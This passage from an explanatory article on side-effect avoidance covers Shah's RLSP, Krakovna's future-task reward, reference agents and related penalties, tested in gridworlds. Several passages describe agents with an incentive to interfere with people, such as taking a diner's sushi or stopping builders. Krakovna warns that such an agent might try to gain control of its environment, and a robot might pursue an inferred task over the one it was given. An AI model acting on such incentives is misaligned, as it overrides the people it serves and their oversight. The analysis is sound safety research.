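A robot that followed only the inferred reward would usually stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing her preferences when she produced $s_0$, so the inferred reward is very likely to rate $s_0$ as the best state there is. But Alice switched the robot on because she wanted something changed. The researchers therefore add her instruction back:

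$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ contains the inferred weights and $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ contains the weights in the reward Alice specified. The number λ sets how much the specified reward counts. A larger λ makes the robot more likely to disturb the house, whereas in AUP it makes the agent more cautious.

The two rewards will often conflict. If Alice has a messy room and asks the robot to tidy it, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to do so, since the mess was there when it arrived. Shah and Krasheninnikov say the robot should ideally notice such conflicts and ask Alice. They describe adding the two rewards as a simple heuristic for demonstrating the algorithm.

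A seemingly more principled alternative to adding the specified and inferred rewards is to centre the Gaussian prior on the specified reward, treating it as a first guess about Alice's preferences, and then update that guess with evidence from the room. Shah and colleagues object that this guess would be predictably wrong, because Alice gives the robot a task in order to change what she has already arranged. When they tested both methods, the two performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust.

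They also suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing, such as going to the black door, and the conditions she wanted to keep while pursuing it, such as an intact vase. The robot would adopt only the conditions. This resembles the split that Lindner's group makes in a designer's reward, but the robot can't separate the two parts by observing a single state. One proposal is to observe houses arranged by several people, assuming that their tasks differ but the conditions they want to keep are largely the same.

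### The vase room, the toy train and the apples

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. They compared it with three other policies. One maximised only the specified reward. Another was also penalised for any difference between the current features and those at the start, which amounts to a starting-state baseline. The third received a relative reachability penalty measured against inaction. The researchers tuned the trade-off between task and caution separately for each method, and in these comparisons they gave RLSP Alice's exact starting point.

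In the vase room, the specified reward covers only the purple door. RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, because Alice had not walked through the vase on her way across. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most paths to her door crossed one. With these weights, the robot went around the vase. It also did so under both penalties, because breaking the vase would have changed a feature and made every state with an intact vase unreachable.

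The toy-train room tests whether a method can separate changes that the agent causes from changes that happen anyway. A train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. One feature records whether the train is broken, and each possible train location has its own feature. The policy with the starting-state penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train's location features stop changing. RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight and gave no weight to any particular location, because a preference about the train's location would not help explain the room. RLSP left the train alone, as did relative reachability, which counts breaking it as irreversible.

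In the apple test, the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to work out the task. There are three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP gave a positive weight to apples in the basket, a negative weight to apples on trees and a small positive weight to carrying an apple. The researchers call the last two weights spurious, but the robot still harvested apples as they had hoped, which it did not do under either penalty.

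| | Specified reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase room | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

In the vase and train rooms, RLSP did no better than relative reachability, which uses no information about Alice. The case for state inference therefore depends on the apples and on a variant of the train room in which RLSP fetched a battery that both penalties discouraged the robot from taking.

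The apple comparison is less fair than it looks in the table, because impact penalties were not designed to discover tasks. A penalty can only subtract from the reward, so when the task reward is zero, a robot under the starting-state penalty can't score higher than the zero it gets for standing still. The result does show that a single state can contain enough information for a robot to infer a task and act on it. The researchers are unsure whether people would want this, since the robot might pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

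They also acknowledge that they built the rooms themselves to show the method's properties. Rooms from earlier work on impact penalties would have been hard to use because, as Shah has explained, no human lived in them before the agent arrived, so their state contains no preferences to infer. His prediction, still unconfirmed, was that a version of RLSP with learned features, a good model of the world and unlimited computing power could pass most of the earlier tests if someone put them in a realistic setting.

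### What the robot has to know beforehand

The robot can infer so much from a single state only because it already knows a lot. Shah and colleagues give it the full transition function and a list of hand-picked features, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

In the constructed example, the robot's inference depends on its transition function. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that a vase survives when somebody walks into it. An intact vase then has a probability of 1 whether or not Alice cares about it, so the odds stay even however many trips she makes. The robot sees the same intact vase as before, but it no longer knows that Alice had to avoid the vase to keep it whole.

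Without a model of how the world works, a robot could still look for repeated patterns and try to preserve them. It might notice many intact vases and no broken ones, and leave vases alone. But most cliffs have no warning signs, as Shah points out, so the same robot might stop people from putting up a sign. With a model, it would know that cliffs lack signs unless somebody makes the effort to install them.

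An accurate model of the world also helps a robot avoid mistaking natural order for evidence of human preferences. Shah has suggested that wherever the world looks surprisingly orderly, a human was probably responsible and probably cared. One reader objected that ice crystals, round planets and anthills are orderly too. But a robot with an accurate model would predict ice crystals whatever Alice wanted, so finding some on her window would not change its estimate of her preferences.

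Readers also suggested skipping the simulated past and penalising changes that are hard to undo. Breaking a vase would then incur a large penalty because the shards are hard to put back together, but breaking a cheap plastic vase with an identical spare in the storeroom would incur little. This is another impact penalty, and it handles things poorly when their value depends on their history. A vase may matter to Alice because of who gave it to her, and tidying a cluttered desk may destroy an order that only its owner understands.

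Shah answered that almost everything people want done is irreversible too, so such a penalty would stop an AI system from doing much of interest. His main point was that the state of the world contains people's preferences, and he thought simulating the past was probably not the best way to extract them.

The features rule out strange preferences. If Alice's reward could be any function of the state, one candidate would give her 3 for the exact arrangement the robot finds and 0 for everything else. In the constructed example, the intact vase has probability 0.88 under this candidate, the same as under a dislike of breakage, because the detour is the only route that produces the arrangement. That state alone therefore can't distinguish the two. A robot that adopted the strange candidate would resist every change to the room, much like an agent with a starting-state baseline. RLSP avoids this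 candidate only because its hand-written feature list includes broken vases but not "exactly this arrangement".

Shah expects powerful AI systems to learn how the world works, because that is a matter of fact, but he is less sure about features. Vases and doors may be natural units that any capable system would recognise, or they may only seem natural because people already divide the world that way. If features do reflect human values, then some of what RLSP appears to learn about Alice was already in the designer's list of features.

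Shah and colleagues hoped to relax both assumptions. A robot cannot learn how the world works from one observation, so it would have to build a model while acting and revise its estimate of Alice's preferences as the model improved. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a later algorithm that learned from a single state to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg.

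### The state as a choice that Alice made

State inference belongs to a wider family of methods that learn from what people do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes many of these methods in the same terms, treating whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, made approximately in line with the reward the person has in mind. It gives the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Whoever lined them up could have left them in a heap.

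Their formalism has two parts. The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have chosen. The grounding function ψ translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. The probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c** is

$$P(c^{*} \mid r,\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^{*}))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

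where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. (It has nothing to do with the penalty weight that some papers also write as β.)

When Alice compares two video clips of the robot, the choice set contains the two clips, and the grounding is trivial. When she presses the off switch, her options are to press it, which corresponds to the robot stopping where it is, or to leave it alone, which corresponds to the robot carrying on. The robot can conclude that Alice prefers stopping and use this later in similar situations.

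For state inference, the choice set contains all the states Alice could have left the house in. The grounding function maps each state to the pasts that end in it, weighted equally, so the formula uses their average reward.

This formula is close to RLSP, but RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts, so a state that Alice could have reached in many ways is more probable. The new formula takes an average instead, so the number of ways makes no difference. Suppose the example had ten equally good detours around the vase instead of one. Under RLSP, the vase would then often survive even if Alice did not care about it, so finding it whole raises the probability that she cares from 50% to only 56%. Under the new formula, that probability rises to 77%, the same as with a single detour. RLSP's answer seems better here, because with ten good routes around the vase, Alice could easily have avoided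 it without caring much about it.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they had to modify the original method to fit it into their scheme. The scheme makes it simple to combine evidence. If the observations are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, as it did for Alice's five trips. It could combine the state of the house with a demonstration, a spoken instruction or a press of the off switch. In the paper's small example gridworld, the modified state inference narrows down the reward as much as a physical correction or a spoken instruction does.

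The scheme also makes it easier to see the risk of misjudging Alice's options. Nobody shows her a list of possible houses, so the robot has to guess which ones she could have brought about. If it includes options she never had, it will read preferences into things she could not help. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong choice set can lead to worse inferences, and that a robot with a wrong model of people may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

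### What Shah wanted from the method

Shah worked on RLSP as a graduate student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). He published two blog posts about the paper in February 2019, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019). Writing for himself and not for his coauthors, he has said that he does not see the method as a drop-in replacement for impact measures and that it is not meant to prevent catastrophe.

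Shah compares the two approaches on three criteria that one might want an impact measure to meet. It should prevent every catastrophe, whichever reward function from a permitted set the agent maximises. It should still let the agent do what people want for at least one reward function in that set. And its design should not depend on human values. Shah doubts that relative reachability or AUP can meet both of the first two criteria. Like Lindner's group, he worries that there may be no penalty weight that works, and that an agent with an intermediate weight could both cause a catastrophe and fail to do what people want.

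State inference gives up independence from human values, but it leaves the agent much freer to do what people want because it does not penalise welcome changes merely because they are changes. The goal is to prevent some bad outcomes, though not every catastrophe, and to learn more about people's preferences without asking more of the people who supervise the system.

Shah does not want a robot to treat the inferred reward as its only goal, partly because the robot learns from the results of Alice's actions, including her failures. Without a model of her mistakes, it cannot tell an outcome she wanted from one she failed to avoid, so it cannot do better than she did and will mostly leave things as they are. He would use state inference as one component of an AI system that follows human norms, such as the common-sense rule that guests don't rearrange the furniture.

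One reader, who understood the main point of impact measures to be preventing catastrophe, was puzzled by the comparison with RLSP and asked which part of the system would prevent catastrophe if RLSP did not. Shah replied that this depended more on the rest of the system. If he had to give an answer, he would say that an AI following norms would not do anything too extreme, but RLSP solves none of the theoretical problems with building such an AI. He thought the observation behind RLSP was important, although he could not explain how it would lead to safe AI.

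The reader also asked how RLSP compared with recording many people's behaviour for months or years and applying inverse reinforcement learning to the recordings. Extending RLSP's simulated past might be cheaper than making more recordings. Shah still expected the recordings to work much better, because they contain far more data and because small errors in RLSP's model of the world or its features lead to large errors in the inferred reward. RLSP's reward captures less of what people care about, but he thought an agent that maximised it might do less harm because it tends to favour leaving things as they are. Even so, he thought maximising either reward would turn out badly.

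## Rewarding the ability to carry out future tasks

RLSP infers Alice's preferences from what she must have done before the robot arrived. The future-task reward from Krakovna and colleagues is instead based on what she may ask for next. The robot earns extra reward for staying able to do other things in her house after it finishes the current task, and it needs no model of Alice or record of her preferences.

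### Why a broken vase matters

Krakovna explained the idea in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. When a robot crosses a room, people have a reason to care about the vase in it because they will keep using the room. Next week Alice may want the robot to put flowers in the vase for a dinner party, which it can't do if it breaks the vase today. If the room existed only for the robot to cross once, nobody would have a reason to care about the vase.

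The 2020 paper models this as two tasks in a row. The robot knows the first task but not the second, and nobody resets the house in between, so the second task starts from whatever state the first leaves behind. Instead of defining side effects, the designer only has to say which tasks might come next. Krakovna and colleagues make the simplest choice and treat every possible state of the environment as an equally likely goal.

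That answer depends on what counts as a state. If a state included the position of every air molecule, the robot could never bring one about on purpose, so no goal would be achievable. Krakovna told AXRP that she wanted the coarsest description that still captures the differences people care about, such as whether a vase is green or red. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features, but had not tried this. Her group criticises RLSP for needing a list of features from the designer, but outside a small simulation their own method would need a similar list or a way to learn one.

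### The basic reward

The extra reward in state *s* is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the robot needs to get from *s* to goal state *i* by the best route, and $F(i)$ is the probability that *i* will be the next task. If all goals are equally likely, the sum is the average of $\gamma^{N_i}$ over the goals. With γ = 0.95, a goal counts for 1 if the robot is already there, 0.81 if it is four steps away and 0 if the robot can never reach it. With one goal of each kind, the average is about 0.60. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one.

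The factor *D* is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Since γ is the probability that the task continues for another step, 1 − γ is the probability that the next task begins now. The discounted values of *D* add up to 1 over an episode of any length, so the robot cannot collect more of the extra reward by finishing the task sooner or later.

At each step, the algorithm estimates the reward by drawing several future tasks at random, simulating the robot pursuing each one from the current state, and averaging the discounted rewards.

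A constructed example shows how this protects the vase. Half of the possible goal states contain a whole vase and half a broken one. Wherever the robot stands, $\gamma^{N_i}$ averages 0.8 over goals that leave the vase as it is and 0.75 over goals that require the robot to break it first. While the vase is whole, the average over all goals is 0.775. Once the vase is broken, every goal with a whole vase counts for 0 and the average falls to 0.4. If the robot breaks the vase on the second step of the four-step path, it loses about 0.34β of the extra reward. The detour lowers its task reward by 0.08, so it goes around the vase whenever β is above about 0.23.

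Krakovna and colleagues give each future task a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise. Real tasks are more complicated, but the researchers expect this to matter little, because a robot that keeps two vases whole can also do a task that needs both. A conference reviewer objected that the method assumes the best policy for every possible goal is available, and asked why anyone with such policies would still need help specifying rewards. But a robot can know how to reach every state of Alice's house without knowing which one she wants. The practical part of the objection is harder to answer, because finding so many policies takes a lot of computation.

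*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) reaches the same idea from a different starting point, an assistance game, which models an agent that works for a human without being sure what the human wants. In this version, the human reveals the true objective later. Until then, the agent does best by trading off its provisional reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats the case where the human has the same chance of revealing the objective at every step. The agent's problem then reduces to maximising an ordinary reward that depends only on the current state, with one part for the expected immediate reward and another for future ability. Neither part depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

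### Tasks that require irreversible actions

A reversibility reward, which an agent earns for being able to return to its starting state, is a future-task reward whose only task is to put everything back as it was.

If the reward covers only one future goal, and that goal needs an egg intact, a robot that breaks the egg for an omelette loses no more reward by setting the kitchen on fire. The older penalty has the same weakness, because it doesn't increase when the robot breaks a second vase. If the reward covers many possible goals, the robot loses more for the fire than for the egg, because breaking the egg rules out only the goals that need it, while the fire rules out almost everything anyone might do in the kitchen.

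A reviewer worried that a robot might never use an egg, since someone might want a cake later. This would happen if β were high enough, so Krakovna and colleagues pick the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task. The robot can then make the omelette, but the designer has to find that value by trial and error, and it may be different for another task.

Another reviewer proposed a museum as a counterexample. To make a robot avoid every statue, the designer would seem to need a future task for each one, whereas a reversibility reward covers them all. Choosing the goals uniformly at random mostly answers this objection. The starting state is one of the possible goals, so the method also discourages everything that a reversibility reward discourages. And if the goals include every combination of whole and broken statues, half of them require any given statue to be whole.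 The chance that none of ten random goals requires a particular statue to be whole is about one in a thousand.

### How the basic reward leads to interference

In the examples so far, only the robot has changed the environment. But the basic reward depends on which goals the robot can reach, so it falls just as much when a person eliminates an option as when the robot does. If someone eats a sandwich, the robot can no longer do any task involving that sandwich, so it can keep its reward up by taking the sandwich away before the person eats it.

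The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues had only described such interference informally. The 2020 paper gives it a definition. Let π′ be the baseline policy, and set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the robot receives only the extra reward. The value of a policy π in this world is

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

The extra reward creates an interference incentive if some policy π has $W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$, where π' is the default policy. A robot that nobody has asked to do anything would then have a reason to depart from the default, and it should have none.

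The paper's smallest example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the world starts in $x_0$. Action *a* moves it to $x_1$, action *b* keeps it in $x_0$, and no action leads back from $x_1$. The baseline policy always takes *a*. One can think of $x_0$ as a dish of sushi on the belt and $x_1$ as the dish after the diner has eaten it. Action *a* then lets the dish pass, and *b* holds it back.

There are two possible future tasks, one for each state. From $x_0$, the agent is already at the first goal and one step from the second, so the two tasks are worth 1 and γ. From $x_1$, they are worth 0 and 1. Compare the default policy with a policy π_int that always takes *b*:

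$$W_{\pi'}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta F(1)$$

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

The second is larger whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With γ = 0.9 and both tasks equally likely, the condition is 0.5 > 0.05, so the agent holds the dish back. It would let the dish pass only if the task that needs the sushi gone were at least ten times as likely as the task that needs it there. With γ = 0.99, the ratio would have to be at least a hundred.

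The threshold is so lopsided because an agent loses almost nothing by waiting. If it stays in $x_0$, it can still reach $x_1$ one step later, but once it moves to $x_1$ it can never return to $x_0$. An agent that values options will therefore try to delay anything irreversible, whether a meal or a flood. Krakovna added a warning to the AXRP interview that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

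Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that the definition specifies which policy should be best when there is no task, but not how the other policies should rank. Their ranking matters once there is a task, because the agent then has to leave the default policy and choose among the others. In the sushi restaurant, the agent should prefer a path to its goal that leaves the dish alone over one that removes it. Krakovna agreed that this was important and said she had not got far with it. She called the definition the best precise one she could find, but not the final answer.

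### The reference agent

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline policy from the start. When the real robot reaches state $s_T$ after *T* steps, the algorithm runs the baseline policy from the starting state for *T* steps to get a reference state $s'_T$. It then draws a future task and simulates two agents pursuing it, one from $s_T$ and one from $s'_T$. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the robot gets the reward only when both have reached the goal.

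The value of a future task therefore depends on the slower of the two:

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

The task is worth $\gamma^5$ whether the robot needs three steps and the reference agent five, or the other way around. The robot gets less reward if it is slower than the reference agent, but no extra reward if it is faster. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the task is worth nothing, even if the robot could reach it easily. So if a diner eats the sushi in the default world, no sushi task counts toward the robot's reward.

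Proposition 1 in the paper confirms that this formula is the correct value for the waiting game. The formula meets the conditions that a value function has to satisfy. If both agents are still on their way, each moves one step closer, so the larger distance shrinks by one and the value grows by a factor of 1/γ. If one has arrived, its distance stays at 0 and the other's distance alone determines the value. When both are at the goal, the value is 1.

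In the two-state world, the reference agent is in $x_1$ from the first step onwards and can never return to $x_0$. An agent that holds the dish back therefore gets nothing for the sushi task. It also remains one step from the other goal, which the reference agent has already reached. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and equally likely tasks, the total extra rewards are:

| | Basic reward | With reference agent |
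|---|---|---|
| Agent lets the dish pass | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Agent holds the dish back | 0.950 | 0.500 |

Proposition 2 extends this to every deterministic world, meaning one without chance events. Take any policy π that is in state $s_T$ at step *T*. The larger of two distances is at least as large as either one, and γ is below 1, so for every goal *i*

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))} \le \gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$$

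The right-hand side is what the robot would get for that goal by following the baseline policy, because it would then be in the reference state. Summing both sides over all goals and all steps gives $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$, so no policy does better than the baseline policy when there is no task.

The proof allows ties, so some other policies may be as good as the default. It also holds only if the robot, following the baseline policy, ends up exactly where the reference agent is, but chance events can separate the two.

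### The return of the inaction baseline

The reference agent is usually an agent that does nothing, so the repair brings back the inaction baseline. In a deterministic world, it also brings back an existing penalty. Let *n* be the robot's distance to a goal and *n′* the reference agent's. Then

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min(\gamma^{n},\gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{n'} - \max\big(0,\; \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}\big)$$

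The last term, averaged over all goals, is the relative reachability penalty. The term before it depends only on the reference state. The robot cannot affect that state as long as the algorithm uses the initial baseline, so maximising the repaired reward amounts to minimising relative reachability. (Under the stepwise baseline, the robot's earlier actions do affect the reference state, and it could raise the first term by saving the sushi.)

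The two methods still differ slightly in timing. Relative reachability applies the full weighted penalty at every step until the task ends, so a robot that has already done damage has an extra incentive to finish quickly. The future-task reward spreads a fixed total weight over the episode, so it doesn't add this incentive.

Krakovna told AXRP that the paper was meant to give existing methods a better theoretical footing, not to introduce a new one. Relative reachability had seemed somewhat ad hoc to her, a formula that looked as though it captured impact, so she was reassured to arrive at nearly the same formula by asking why side effects matter.

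Only the basic version avoids measuring impact against inaction, but it also gives the robot a reason to take people's food. The repaired version removes that reason by ignoring whatever the default would have destroyed, so it gives the robot no more reason to close Alice's valve than relative reachability does. Krakovna and colleagues also treat the baseline policy as given and leave open how to choose it.

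### Sushi, vases, boxes and coins

The group tested both versions in gridworlds. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, such as a coin.

Sushi is the conveyor-belt restaurant from the 2018 experiments, except that removing the dish now takes extra steps, so an agent that interferes loses some task reward. In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase. Box also comes from the 2018 experiments, and the agent can either jam the box into a corner or take a slightly longer path that keeps it movable.

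Soko-coin is based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. It has two or three coins and the same number of boxes, and the agent has to collect all the coins. The quickest way to do this is to push boxes into positions they can't leave. The coins vanish when the agent picks them up, so it cannot finish without doing something irreversible.

The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The researchers compared agents that received no extra reward, a reversibility reward, or the future-task reward, which they tested with and without a baseline policy. They computed the future-task reward both exactly and approximately. The exact method stores the value of every goal from every state. The approximate method trains a small neural network, called a universal value function approximator, to estimate these values.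 At each update, the network learns from ten goals drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent has visited.

The figures below are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training. The exact agents had 10 training runs with different random seeds, and the approximate agents had 50. The Sushi column counts interference and the others count side effects.

| | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
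|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agents behaved as the theory predicts. The agent without a baseline took the longer path in every episode to get the sushi off the belt, while the agent with a baseline went straight to its goal. Both avoided all side effects in the other rooms where the researchers could run them. Neither had a result for three boxes, because the exact method ran out of memory.

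The reversibility agent saved the vase because nothing in that room forced it to make a permanent change. In Box and Soko-coin, it lost its extra reward whatever it did, so it behaved like an agent with no extra reward. Its perfect score in Sushi is misleading for the same reason. The dish and the agent can never both return to where they began, so the reversibility reward is always 0 and gives the agent no reason to interfere. Krakovna described this to AXRP as an artefact of the gridworld.

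The approximate agents were less reliable. In Sushi, adding a baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. It made no difference in the other rooms, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. In the three-box room, side effects fell from 3 to 1.04, so the agent still ruined about one box per episode. It also broke the vase in roughly one episode in eight.

Differences other than the neural network may explain part of the gap. The exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and the approximate ones 0.95. In Soko-coin, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the approximate ones for 100,000. The researchers also tuned β differently, requiring exact agents to earn the full task reward but approximate ones only 90% of it.

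The experiments support the claim that counting many possible goals works better than counting only the starting state. They do not compare the method with relative reachability or AUP, which had already passed similar tests in the 2018 paper. Reviewers noted that the rooms were simple, although one considered the conceptual analysis the main contribution and did not mind. The interference test covers only one kind of default, a meal that the diner wants, and it counts every removal of the dish as a failure.

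### Other people's future tasks

Because the future-task reward covers only the robot's own options, a robot that cannot reach a high shelf loses nothing by blocking Alice's way to it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, keep the form of the basic reward but let it count what others could achieve. When the robot finishes its task in state *s*, it receives an additional

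$$\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s)$$

Each *V* is a guess about how well another person or agent could do from that state, $P(V)$ is the probability of that guess, and the "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much weight others get. When the discount factor is 1, the basic reward from Krakovna's group is a special case in which every *V* is a guess about how well the robot itself could do.

One of their experiments uses a gridworld modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each need to build a box in a factory, and there is only one key. An agent loses 1 point for every step it takes. With $\alpha_2$ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second agent can't finish and scores −123. The first agent would lose 1 point by returning the key and save the second 90, so it returns the key once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent steps aside and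 lets the second use the key first, which loses the first agent 8 points and gains the second 8.

In another experiment, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. Under the reward above, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. If its reward depends on the worst-off agent, it minimises the doll's distance from the agent furthest away. A third version of the reward gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. The first agent then leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others. This version limits the reward much as the reference agent does, but its baseline is the starting state instead of inaction.

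Unlike the basic reward, these rewards require someone to supply guesses about what other people want and can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain realistic guesses. They also warn that an agent may avoid finishing its task if finishing would trigger a penalty for the state it leaves to others.

An agent that helps one person can hinder another, even when its guesses are correct. In a third experiment, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. When the owner's coefficient is 1, the first agent takes a longer path around the garden. When the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and another agent then has to take the longer path too.

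## Whether either method can tell a welcome rescue from meddling

A robot that closes the valve to keep Alice's kitchen from flooding is helping, while one that takes sushi off the belt is meddling, because the diner wants it. Krakovna and colleagues' definition counts both actions as interference, because neither serves the task. Their proof about the reference agent shows that no policy can beat the default in a deterministic world when there is no task. It therefore also implies that in such a world, the repaired future-task reward never gives a robot a reason to carry out a rescue that nobody asked for.

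The definition also covers accidents, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. A person walks into a room where an agent is doing nothing, and 10% of the time the person knocks over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone when this happens, and to avoid breaking the vase when the person doesn't. The person would presumably welcome a warning, but the definition treats this accident the same way as the diner's meal.

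### The same numbers for a flood and a meal

Suppose γ = 0.9 and each place has one future goal: a dry floor in the kitchen and an uneaten dish in the restaurant. A robot that intervenes ends up two steps from the goal, which is then worth 0.9², or 0.81. If the robot does nothing, the goal becomes unreachable and is worth 0. Doing nothing is also the baseline policy, so the goal is worth 0 to the reference agent too.

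The table shows how intervening changes the robot's reward under each formula. It leaves out weights such as β, which are the same in both places.

| | Calculation | Closing the valve | Taking the sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic future-task reward | 0.81 − 0 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| Future-task reward with reference agent | min(0.81, 0) − min(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability penalty | max(0, 0 − 0.81) | 0 | 0 |
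| AUP-style symmetric penalty | $\lvert 0.81 - 0 \rvert$ | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The two columns are identical because each formula depends only on how far the robot is from its goals. Changing β or λ would not make them differ, since it would change both by the same factor.

A fuller calculation also includes goals that need the default outcome, such as a flooded floor or an empty plate. A robot that did nothing has already reached that outcome, so this second goal is worth 1. A robot that intervened could still reach it in two steps by reopening the valve or putting the dish back, so the goal is worth 0.81. Summed over both goals, intervening now gains 0.62 under the basic reward. It loses 0.19 under the repaired reward and under relative reachability, and 1.00 under the symmetric penalty. The columns still match, but the repaired reward now slightly favours letting the flood happen.

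A theorem in *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes this problem worse for AUP. If an action changes how well an agent could pursue one goal, it also changes how well the agent could pursue at least one other. The theoretical version of AUP penalizes such changes for every possible goal, so it always penalizes a rescue that helps with the agent's own goal.

### Large losses and small ones

One could reply that a real flood destroys far more than eating a real meal does, much as hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon.

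Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals. The flood puts 60 of them out of reach, and eating the sushi puts one out of reach. If each of these goals is again worth 0.81 after an intervention, closing the valve raises the basic future-task reward by 0.486, and taking the sushi raises it by 0.0081. With β = 1 and an intervention that reduces task reward by 0.1, the robot closes the valve and leaves the sushi alone, which is what people want.

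Now suppose Alice hires builders to tear out the old kitchen. This also puts 60 goals out of reach, so the robot gains 0.486 by stopping the builders. The robot can also fail to make a small rescue that Alice would welcome. If a draught is about to blow her only photograph of her grandmother into the fire, catching it preserves perhaps one goal in a hundred, so the robot does nothing. Large, sudden losses are mostly unwelcome, so the size of a loss is some evidence that Alice would want it prevented, but the robot would still need to know about the exceptions.

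The other formulas do no better when the disaster is larger. The repaired reward and relative reachability give no weight to any goal that the default destroys, whether there is one or sixty. The symmetric penalty grows with the number of goals saved, so it most strongly discourages the robot from preventing the largest disasters.

Lindner and colleagues make a related argument about a chemical plant. An AI system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that is not running. It can choose between several reactions. If the one with the least waste produces mostly toxins, the penalty favors it over a reaction that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Weighting the penalty heavily makes the system shut the plant down, while weighting it lightly risks releasing the toxins. They add that the system should capture carbon dioxide if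 it found a way to do so at no cost, but an impact penalty would discourage this.

They conclude that the measure needs some notion of value, and they write the general form as

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $V_x$ is the value of a state according to value source $x$, $w_x$ is the weight of that source, and $f$ turns a difference in value into a penalty. AUP weights all sources equally and uses the absolute value for $f$.

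Suppose instead that *f* keeps the sign of the difference, with weights of 1 for a dry floor and 0 for an uneaten dish. Closing the valve then gives a penalty of −0.81, which is a reward, and taking the dish gives a penalty of 0. This separates the two cases, but only because somebody chose the weights. Lindner and colleagues call the choice of values an open problem, because a designer who has to value every kind of effect can make the same omissions as one who writes the reward by hand.

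### Warning people about a disaster

The symmetric penalty also applies to rescues. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* pointed out that an AUP agent could not stop a natural disaster that was about to wipe out humanity, because stopping it would have too much impact. Turner agreed that this was high impact and said it was not a job for a low-impact agent. He thought such an agent would be more useful as a technical adviser that helped people design another system for the job.

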